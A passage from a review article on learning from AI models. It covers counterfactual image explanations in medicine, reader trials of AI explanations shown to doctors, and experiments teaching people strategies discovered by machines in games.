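| Low haemoglobin, from a photograph of the eye | Fainter vessels on the eye's surface | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin, from a photograph of the eye | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder |
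| High blood sugar, from a photograph of the eye | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign, perhaps of gland disease |
| Smoking, from the retina | Wider veins | Known sign |
| High blood pressure, from the retina | Narrower small arteries | Known sign |
| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels in the layer behind it | Opposite of earlier research |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
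| Abnormal chest X-ray | Poor exposure | Probably a confounder |
| Black race, from a chest X-ray | More prominent bones | Unresolved, with social and environmental causes possible |

The known signs serve as a check on the method. Smoking widens retinal veins, and although nobody built this fact into the classifier or the generator, the animations showed wider veins. This makes it more credible that the unfamiliar attributes also reflect something the classifier uses.

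Some of the cues are confounders. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. The same classifier also predicted sex, and thicker eyeliner raised its score for "female" too, which supports this explanation. Poor exposure probably marks X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Such a cue can also be hard to describe. The preprint, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), calls it underexposure in the abstract and overexposure, meaning darker images, in the results.

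The panel's explanations deserve some scepticism, because several came after a result that was the opposite of what was expected. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, and so does high blood sugar, but a thicker ring lowered the blood-sugar score. The panel suggested that the screening programme behind the data had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. On chest X-rays, a high collarbone suggests that the patient was X-rayed in hospital with a portable machine. Black patients are in hospital more often, so the panel expected a high collarbone to raise the score for Black race. When it lowered the score instead, the panel suggested that the training data had an unusual mix of patients. Both explanations are plausible and testable, but the panel could probably have explained the opposite results as well.

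Lang and colleagues describe the panel's interpretations as hypotheses and warn that the method does not establish causes. In some cases, experts could see a change in the animation but could not describe or explain it. Lang and colleagues also expect the generator to struggle with ordinary skin photographs because the background, angle and lighting vary too much.

### Whether the generator can invent a feature

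A generated image depends on both the generator and the classifier, so a difference that a doctor sees may come from the generator rather than the classifier. Suppose photographs with high malignancy scores often include a ruler, but rulers don't affect the classifier's scores. In the original version of DeGrave's method, the network that detects fakes compares a generated "malignant" image with real images that received similar scores. Adding a ruler makes the generated image look more like those real images, so the generator may add one. DeGrave and colleagues changed the comparison to all real images, which removes this reason to add a ruler. The penalty for changes that are hard to undo makes adding one even less likely.

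Their conclusion that every difference in a pair matters to the classifier seems too strong, because a generator could also move the score with pixel changes too faint to see, while the visible change has little effect. It could also change two things together, as it did with skin tone and lighting. The safest check is to edit the suspected feature in real images and see whether the score moves. DeGrave and colleagues did this for colour, but had no reliable way to add or remove a feature like a pigment network without altering anything else.

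Another check is to test the method on a model whose correct explanation is already known. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) includes six ECG models that predict simple measurements, such as the height of a particular wave. If a tracing generated to show a taller wave changed the rhythm instead, something would be wrong with the method.

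A generator can also leave out a feature that the classifier uses. The original version of DeGrave's method blurred fine details such as hair, which influence some classifiers. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes the difficulty of generating realistic examples as the main limitation of the whole approach.

Diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, may produce more realistic images than older generators. *Leveraging Vision Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image Attribute Relationships* (2025) uses a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion, and *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) adapts general image models to X-rays. But greater realism makes an invented feature harder to spot. If someone asks such a model to change the patient's age or disease in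 an image, the result shows what the generator associates with that attribute. It shows what a particular classifier responds to only if the classifier's score guides the change or someone checks the score afterwards.

Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem because they need no generated images. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied one to a mammogram model. Some features were most active on the masses and calcium deposits that doctors had marked, while others revealed confounders. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026), ten features preserved up to 87.8 per cent of a medical image model's performance on downstream tasks, and ten would be a manageable number to teach.

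These features are hard to name. Wesp and colleagues used a language model to describe the features, and Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, did much the same for a chest X-ray model. A language model is likely to describe a feature in terms that doctors already use, so it could easily give a new sign the name of a familiar one.

### Telling a sign from a shortcut

The same method, applied to the same kind of photograph, identified both eyeliner and pale eyelid margins. The animations alone could not show that the eyeliner was an artefact and the pale margins were possibly a symptom. The panel knew that make-up doesn't cause anaemia, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new sign, so experts can't tell it apart from an artefact they haven't thought of.

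Researchers can start by measuring the cue in real images and comparing similar patients. If eyeliner predicts low haemoglobin only because most people who wear it are women, who tend to have lower haemoglobin, it should lose most of its predictive value among women of the same age. Data from other hospitals can reveal that a model relies on a quirk of one clinic's camera. They are less useful for detecting a shortcut that most hospitals share, such as the use of portable X-rays for very ill patients.

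A biological mechanism also helps, although people can easily invent one after the fact. In a more demanding, prospective test, researchers define the cue in advance, record it in new patients and wait to see who develops the disease. To find out whether acting on the cue helps anyone, they also have to randomly assign patients to different care.

One sign found in ECGs has gone through more of these checks than most. In June 2026 Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* on a network that predicts sudden cardiac death from a ten-second ECG, trained on Swedish ECGs linked to death certificates. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the network flagged about 2.2 per cent of patients, who died suddenly at a rate of 7 per cent a year, compared with 4.6 per cent for patients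 flagged by the usual ultrasound measure of how well the heart pumps.

The researchers then trained a generator to gradually turn a low-risk patient's tracing into a high-risk one. Cardiologists were familiar with many of the changes, but not with a slight slurring of the line in lead aVL, one of the twelve views of the heart that an ECG records.

A reviewer asked whether the slurring in lead aVL kept appearing when the researchers repeated the process, and how much of the network's skill came from that lead. *Peer Review File* (2026) gives the answers, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Over several runs, aVL consistently showed the most visible change, but slurring measured in most other leads predicted death about as well. Networks trained on a single lead had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.84 for all twelve leads together. The generated tracings had drawn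 attention to the lead where the change was easiest to see, although the information was spread across the whole recording.

The slurring also captures only a small part of the information the network uses. Two simple measures of it in aVL each had an AUC of 0.58. Among the 1.8 per cent of tracings that scored highest on the better measure, 1.6 per cent preceded a sudden cardiac death within a year, about three times the 0.5 per cent rate for all tracings. Among the 1.8 per cent that the network ranked highest, the rate was 6.1 per cent, about twelve times the overall rate. Still, the slurring added information beyond a related sign that cardiologists already use.

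According to Obermeyer's slides for the Liver Forum, the sign also predicted sudden death or dangerous heart rhythms outside Sweden, in Taiwan and California. The slides suggest that heart scarring could explain the link by scattering the electrical signal and triggering a fatal rhythm. Heart scans showed mild, diffuse scarring in 33 per cent of high-risk patients and in none of the others. Confirming this explanation would take biopsies of heart muscle, which are hard to justify for research alone.

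Prospective evidence is still missing, and Patient Care Online (2026) calls for randomised trials before doctors use the network to guide treatment. An early version of the study estimated that defibrillators, implants that can stop a lethal rhythm, cut deaths among high-risk patients by 60.3 per cent. That estimate came from medical records, and doctors may have given the implants to patients who were likely to live longer anyway. Obermeyer suggests using the ECG result to decide who should have further tests, but doesn't recommend implanting a defibrillator because of that result alone. Further testing could help patients even if the scarring explanation is wrong.

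## Trials of AI explanations shown to doctors during diagnosis

Doctors can also see a model's reasons alongside its answer while making a diagnosis. Researchers compare such displays in reader studies, in which people diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without help. Nearly all of these studies measure assisted performance, so people may score higher only because they deferred to the model. The studies also cannot show whether regular use makes people worse at diagnosing alone.

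Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases. If a doctor using it is right in a share a of the cases the model gets right, and in a share b of those it gets wrong, the doctor's accuracy is

p · a + (1 − p) · b

A doctor who always copies the model is right when the model is right and wrong when it is wrong, so the doctor's accuracy equals the model's. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time and the doctor scored 65 per cent alone, copying adds 15 percentage points without teaching the doctor anything. A good explanation would make doctors more accurate when the model is right without making them less accurate when it is wrong. The most informative trials therefore report doctors' accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong.

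### Probabilities, risk scores and similar images

In 2020 Tschandl and colleagues compared several ways of displaying a network's output. They had 302 raters from 41 countries, just over half of them dermatologists, sort images of skin growths into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of the displays. Tschandl's team also taught medical students to look for sun damage around keratoses.

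The raters' accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent when they could see the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses. A single probability that the growth was malignant did not help, probably because raters had to choose a specific diagnosis. An 84 per cent probability of malignancy, for example, doesn't distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, since both are cancers. Showing raters similar images with known diagnoses did not help either. They spent 16.5 seconds on a case with these images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and opened fewer of the images as the study went on.

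The network alone correctly diagnosed 80.3 per cent of its test images, so the raters could have reached 77.0 per cent largely by accepting its first choice, though they were somewhat more selective than that. When experts disagreed with the network, they switched to another diagnosis 54 per cent of the time if they had been unsure and 30 per cent if they had been confident. Confident experts gained nothing from the display because they were usually right already. The least experienced raters tended to defer to the network even when they were confident.

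Tschandl and colleagues then tested what happens when the network is wrong. Whenever its first choice was correct, they altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. With the normal output, the 155 raters in this test had a median gain of 9.5 points. With the altered output, they had a median loss of 6.3 points, and even raters with more than ten years' experience did worse than they had alone. This automation bias occurred without any explanation to make the wrong answers more convincing.

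### Reasons in a dermatologist's own terms

An explanation might protect doctors from such mistakes if it gave them something to check. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a system on images that fourteen dermatologists had labelled with features they use themselves, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a growth. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of these features. It outlines each detected feature on the image and, unlike a heat map, names it.

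The researchers asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in three phases: first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and reasons. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2 per cent, 72.3 per cent and 73.2 per cent respectively. The gain from adding reasons was too small to distinguish from chance. But with the reasons, the clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnoses about 12 per cent higher than with the diagnosis alone, and their trust in the system's decisions about 18 per cent higher.

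Greater trust in the system helps only when its diagnosis is right. In the third phase, the clinicians could see when the system was uncertain, but they trusted its uncertain predictions exactly as much as its confident ones. They accepted 63 per cent of its mistakes when they saw only the diagnosis and 68 per cent when they also saw the reasons. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasons helped them catch errors.

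A follow-up had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7 per cent with its explanations as well. That gain of 2.8 points equals a little under half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

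The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a gain and the earlier one did not. The new system was more accurate, and it showed only the reason it was most confident about, while the old one listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. These explanations are sensible, but the order of the phases could also explain the gain, because everyone saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and then again with the reasons. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look might help even someone who has forgotten the first. A group that saw the diagnosis alone both times would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look.

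The eye-tracking suggests that the dermatologists weren't accepting the diagnoses blindly. With the reasons on screen, their eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the system and 16.7 when they agreed. The difference was about as large without the reasons, so disagreement itself seems to have prompted the extra looking.

The two studies also conflict on who benefits. In the 2024 study, clinicians who took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy gained most from the AI's reasons, while those who rarely practised dermoscopy did best with the AI's diagnosis alone. In the 2025 study, the researchers found no link between benefit and experience, but they measured experience in years as a dermatologist, and someone can work for many years without using a dermatoscope much.

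This kind of system takes its reasons from a list that dermatologists wrote, so it can't pass on knowledge unique to the machine, whatever its effect on accuracy. It could still teach beginners what specialists already know.

### Fluent text and wrong answers

Language models can produce an explanation for any diagnosis, including a wrong one. Xu, Hu and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how such explanations affect people with different amounts of training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The main results are unchanged from the preprint, judging by the published figures reported in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

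In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly ten. Every participant saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, three similar images, or a short explanation by OpenAI's GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The figures for heat maps and similar images come from the preprint.

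| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each display that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, which is what deference would produce. The written explanation came out ahead overall only because the AI was right so often. Its net effect over 12 photographs was

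(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the written explanation would have lowered their scores by 3.9 points and the bare prediction by 3.0. These figures are rough, because people might have noticed that such an AI was unreliable and stopped listening to it. But they show that the error rate used in a trial can determine which display gives better results.

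The researchers gave GPT-4V another model's diagnosis and asked it for reasons, so its explanations could not have warned anyone about a mistake. In one case, the diagnostic model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves did not match in shape. That sounds like evidence to someone who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign. Lay people followed correct advice more readily with the written explanations than with heat maps or similar images, and the difference was especially clear when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

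### Were the physicians really resistant?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79 per cent of the time. The physicians' first-choice accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, however it was displayed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall".

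The evidence for the firewall is weaker than it looks. Wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 21 points, but it could not have lowered the physicians' accuracy that much, because their first choice was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases without help. A physician who was going to be wrong anyway can adopt the AI's wrong answer without becoming less accurate.

The researchers' measure of deference has the same problem. They call people deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, which was usually two or three cases. A physician with an 11.5 per cent chance of solving each one would get them all wrong about three times in four without looking at the AI. The measure also almost guarantees that "deferential" people will have lower unaided scores, which is one of the study's findings.

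A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Some evidence also suggests that the physicians used the explanations critically. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with the written explanations than without AI, though the explanations didn't make them more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) suggests that doctors can be misled when they have more to lose. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays. All had training in reading X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

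Overall accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people did 6.2 points worse with the written explanation than with the heat map, and 7.3 points worse than with both together. Written explanations for a wrong diagnosis were especially misleading when they contained a lot of accurate information, such as a correct description of a shadow on the lung.

Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made all four versions equally accurate. Doctors' stated preferences are evidently a poor basis for choosing a display.

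Text and a heat map together worked best when the AI gave a sound explanation for a right answer or a poor one for a wrong answer. In those cases, people scored 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. But a hospital can't arrange this, because it would have to know in advance which answers were wrong.

### A trial in which reasoning seemed to help

The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and a short description of the patient. One group worked alone. The second saw a short answer from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with brief comments, and the fourth saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step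 reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer. The list of five added 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a statement from LMU University Hospital, one of the institutions involved, says the reasoning helped because doctors could compare it with what they know and so recognise errors.

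In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the same eye socket, and growths in her liver and spine. The step-by-step explanation linked the long blindness to a tumour that had started in the eye, and correctly identified a melanoma that had spread. A radiologist could check each part of that argument. The list of five diagnoses put a different kind of spreading cancer first and didn't include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that such a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

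The figures on errors only partly support this account. When GPT-4's first suggestion and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the suggestion 80.0 per cent of the time with the list, 30.4 per cent with the reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the short answer. They therefore followed wrong suggestions much less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the short answer, which gave hardly any reasons. The evidence is also limited, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning.

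A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the advice was more accurate. The researchers generated each format with a separate request, so GPT-4's answers varied between them. It was right in 80 per cent of cases when it gave its reasoning, 75 per cent when it gave a short answer and 65 per cent when it gave a list, counting only the first item. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0 per cent with the reasoning, 89.6 per cent with the short answer and 95.8 per cent with the list, and the reasoning had no significant advantage.

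The researchers note that this comparison left out the cases where help mattered most. When they included all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists who saw its reasoning still did better. So the reasoning itself may have helped, but by much less than 12.2 points. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning.

### Why the two trials disagree

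Xu and colleagues found that a written explanation helped physicians less than a prediction alone, while Spitzer and colleagues found that it helped them more. The trials differed in almost every way that might have affected the results.

| | Xu and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 153 primary care physicians, working outside their specialty | 101 radiologists, with 13.6 years' experience on average |
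| Material | A photograph of the skin | Scans and a description of the patient |
| Explanation | Brief reasons for another model's answer | Step-by-step reasons for the model's own answer |
| AI accuracy | About 79 per cent with every display | 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the display |
| Effect of explanation compared with a plain answer | −8.1 points (95% interval −20.7 to 4.4) | +7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) |

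The difference in AI accuracy probably explains much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues gave every group predictions of the same quality and varied only what accompanied them, so their study is the cleaner test of explanations. Spitzer and colleagues varied explanation and accuracy together. This is realistic, since a hospital that asks a language model for its reasoning will also get different answers, but it makes the benefit of reading the reasons harder to isolate.

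The doctors' specialty and the case material probably matter as well. A radiologist can check whether a described mass is on the scan and whether the patient's history fits. A family doctor who can name one skin disease in nine from a photograph has much less to check an explanation against. How the explanation was produced may also matter, because GPT-4V had to justify whatever diagnosis it was given, while GPT-4 could choose one that fitted its reasons. But in the published example GPT-4 states its diagnosis before its reasons, so those reasons could also be a justification of an answer it had already reached.

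The 95 per cent intervals of the two estimates overlap between 0.3 and 4.4 points, so both trials are compatible with a small benefit. Neither trial shows that written reasons make doctors better at catching an AI's mistakes than an answer alone does.

### Before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the advice. Half the participants made their own diagnosis first and could then revise it with the AI's help. The others saw the advice from the start, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

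Final accuracy was nearly the same whether or not people saw the advice first, for both lay people and physicians. But seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential lay people rose by 8.4 percentage points on average, though this could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, with written explanations, but that is only three or four people, since each combination of display and order had about 19 physicians. More deference need not change overall accuracy, because people gain about as much from following good advice more often as they lose from following bad advice more often.

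The AI's advice was hidden in the second round, but this still did not test unaided performance, because people were looking at the same photograph and could remember the advice.

Spitzer and colleagues cite conflicting earlier research, in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Both findings could be true, because early advice may help a doctor who has no idea what the disease is and harm one who would otherwise have diagnosed it correctly.

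### What a display should do for experts and beginners

There is a reasonable but not strong case for asking experts for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's output. Doing so may reduce deference, and it doesn't seem to lower final accuracy. It also gives the program a chance to record whether the doctor is confident. Confident experts in Tschandl's study gained nothing from the network's probabilities, so a program could offer them less help and offer more to those who are unsure. None of these trials tested a display that adapts in this way.

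In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports a related proposal from Xu's team, in which the AI responds to the user's diagnosis by pointing out other conditions to consider. The radiology trial is a reason for caution, because its list of five did so badly. Tschandl's raters did well with a list of seven, but possibly because they had only those seven diagnoses to choose from, so the list always included the right one. In ordinary practice, any list can leave out the right diagnosis, so the program should at least make clear that others are possible.

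A display that gives experts reasons should name features and mark where they are, so that a doctor can check them and disagree. The evidence for this is modest and comes mainly from the 2.8-point gain in the eye-tracking study and the finding that adding a heat map reduced the harm from written explanations on chest X-rays.

The clearest lesson is not to show beginners fluent text that merely defends an answer. The evidence for this is fairly good, since lay people and non-specialist doctors both followed wrong advice more often when they read such text. It is less clear what to show them instead. Xu and colleagues suggest similar images, because these encourage people to compare cases for themselves, but in their experiment the images did slightly more harm than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong. Tschandl's raters largely stopped using similar images. Showing the AI's uncertainty,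 another common suggestion, made no difference to trust in the 2024 melanoma study. An accurate model and a second opinion from a specialist may protect a beginner better than any of these displays.

None of these trials tested people on new cases without the AI, so they don't show whether a display that is poor at preventing errors could still help people learn. Chanda's system would be a good candidate for such a test because it outlines named features that a trainee could later look for without the AI.

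## Ways of teaching machine-found strategies: rules, examples, commentary and dialogue

Unlike the medical trials, many experiments with invented games and puzzles taught people strategies and then tested them on new problems. The strategies were far simpler than AlphaZero's, and most of the learners were students or online volunteers, not experts. But several of the experiments included a comparison group that practised without the machine's lesson, which the grandmaster study lacked.

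### Written rules

The 2018 experiment that first met Michie's third grade taught people with written rules. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton and colleagues describe an invented chemistry problem with the same hidden structure as a family tree. Two items counted as a pair if a third item linked them, as a parent links a grandparent to a grandchild. A program called Metagol worked out the rules from a handful of examples by searching for short logical rules that covered all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

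The participants were 43 students who already knew Prolog, the programming language in which Metagol writes its rules. First, 22 of them studied the examples and tried to find the rules themselves, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar set of questions. A separate group of 21 saw the rules from the start and averaged 4.33, so practice on the first test can't explain most of the improvement.

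It is less certain that the students had learned the rules. The paper defines comprehension as the ability to use a rule "without further sight" of it. But in a related experiment in the paper, the rules appeared again on the page with the first question, and the account of the chemistry experiment does not mention hiding them. The high scores may show only that people can apply a rule they can see, which is closer to assisted performance than to learning.

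### When a correct rule makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested rules of this kind in the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying nine territories, and win by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. The disguise was necessary because many adults already play noughts and crosses well, and three earlier trials with the ordinary game had found no consistent effect.

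A program called MIPlain learned the winning strategy in terms of pairs. A pair is two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free. In plain English, its rules were:

- **To win in one move:** take the territory that completes a set of three.
- **To win in two moves:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **To win in three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that once your opponent blocks it you can reach the position with two pairs.

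For the main comparison, 58 online volunteers with middling scores on a first test were randomly split into two groups of 29. Everyone studied nine training positions and saw the right moves. One group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. Both groups then took a second test without explanations, on rotated and flipped versions of the first test's positions.

The group that saw the explanations outscored the other group on two-move wins (p = 0.028). The explanations made no clear difference on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the group that saw them got worse (p = 0.005), although the explanations were correct.

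Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" to account for this. An explanation helps only if it meets two conditions. First, the strategy has to be simple enough to learn. They measure this by counting the strategies of the same form that a learner might have to search through, which they put at

mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of rules in the strategy, m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the maximum number of conditions in a rule. In this game m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so the formula reduces to 32ⁿ. From people's written descriptions of their play, the researchers estimated that the online volunteers could manage two rules, or about a thousand possibilities, and a group of university students four, or about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion.

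Second, applying the rule has to take less mental effort than working out the answer from scratch. The one-move rule fails this condition, because anyone who can apply it can already see the winning move.

The general idea is sensible, but the exact limits are doubtful. Ai and colleagues estimated them from descriptions by 30 volunteers and 13 students, in the same experiments the limits are meant to explain. The formula also counts how many strategies a person might have to search through, which seems more relevant to discovering a strategy than to remembering one that someone has just explained. A simpler explanation for the harm, which the researchers also suggest, is that people may have remembered only part of the strategy. A player who remembers "make one pair" but forgets what has to follow could easily do worse than one who just looks at the board.

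This could be a problem in chess, where useful ideas tend to come with several conditions. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for learning chess strategies as programs that a computer can run. These programs are explicit, but a player could use them in a game only if they were also short enough to remember.

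### Practice with feedback on how people decide

A tutor can also teach a strategy without stating it, by correcting people while they think. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), Callaway, Jain and colleagues built such a tutor for a game in which players move a spider through a web to collect money. Every location hides a gain or a loss. Before choosing a path, players can click on a location and pay $1 to reveal what it hides, so their clicks show what they are thinking about.

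The largest possible amount rises from $4 at the first step to $8 at the second and $48 at the third. The researchers computed the best strategy, which is to look at the possible final destinations first and, if one is worth $48, to go there immediately without checking the steps along the way.

The tutor scores each click as

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

where b is what the player knows so far, c is the click they made, and Q is the expected result of a click followed by the best possible play. The maximum is over every option c′ the player had. Suppose there were only two paths and the player could afford one click. The last location on a path is equally likely to hold +48, +24, −24 or −48. A player who looks there can take that path if the number is positive and the other path if it is negative. That is worth (48 + 24)/4 = $18 on average, or $17 after paying for the click. At the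 first step the possible amounts are only 4 and 2, so the same calculation gives $0.50. Clicking there first would have a loss of $16.50.

After a poor click, the tutor makes the player wait and highlights what they should have looked at. Callaway and colleagues compared this with telling people which move would have been better, and with practice alone. All the groups then took a test without feedback. In the table, 0 is the result of choosing at random and 100 is optimal or close to it.

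| Test | Feedback on clicks | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight-planning game a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Web with no obvious pattern (separate training) | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip by looking up hotel prices | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Being told the better move helped hardly more than practice alone. That is a little discouraging for the method used with the grandmasters, although they also saw the lines that followed AlphaZero's moves. A chess version of this tutor would have to respond to the moves a player considers, not only the one they choose.

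The delay mattered too. In a separate experiment, people scored 87.5 with both the delay and the highlighted answer, 77.7 with only the delay, 71.8 with only the answer and 75.8 with neither. Highlighting the answer was evidently not enough on its own to change people's habits.

Much of the benefit disappeared when the task looked different. Almost everyone who trained with the tutor learned to check the final destinations first. In the road-trip task, however, they did the equivalent only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for people who had practised without the tutor. People also kept using the strategy where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors for real decisions.

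A later tutor taught people a computer-discovered strategy for choosing between projects. According to *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024), the tutor's users scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than people without a tutor. They applied one element of the strategy 56 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those without, so many of them had only partly learned it.

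### Passing a strategy from person to person

For a machine's discovery to become part of what people know, those who learn it have to be able to pass it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 online participants. Each player made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. Players who avoided losses could earn up to 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 in order to reach the links worth 400, which could earn

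7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

A learning program found this strategy in about five minutes, over 20,000 practice runs. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines found it.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines. Everyone in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' average scores but not which were machines. They watched that player's moves, copied them and tried the same network alone. They then played new networks, and the next generation learned from their recorded moves.

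The strategy survived through every generation in nine of the 15 populations that started with machines and died out in the other six. On average, the generation that could learn directly from machines scored about 405 points more than its counterpart in the all-human populations. By the last generation, the lead had fallen to about 229 points.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of the players in each later generation described the idea of accepting losses when asked to write down their strategy. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written sentence would have saved the strategy in the six populations that lost it. A sentence would probably have helped, because "take the early losses" is short enough to fit inside Ai and colleagues' window.

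These were favourable conditions for learning from a machine. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies unaided and couldn't learn ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves, so the researchers chose a task of intermediate difficulty. They also removed the roughly 9 per cent of networks where avoiding losses worked better, so learners met no such exceptions. Learners could also easily tell from the scores whom to copy. In chess, the result of a game is a less reliable sign of whether a player's idea was good.

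### Commentary tied to an engine

Chess players are used to learning from annotated games, and a language model can annotate any number of them. The obvious danger is that it will write convincingly about a position it has misunderstood. Concept-guided commentary tries to prevent this by basing the text on what a stronger chess program has computed. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, credit Jaechang Kim and colleagues (2025) with combining extracted chess concepts and language models in this way. In outline, such a system can work as follows:

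1. It runs the positions before and after a move through a chess network.
2. It uses concept vectors to score ideas such as space and king safety in both positions.
3. It selects the ideas whose scores changed most.
4. It gives them to a language model, along with the engine's evaluation and expected line, and the language model turns them into sentences.

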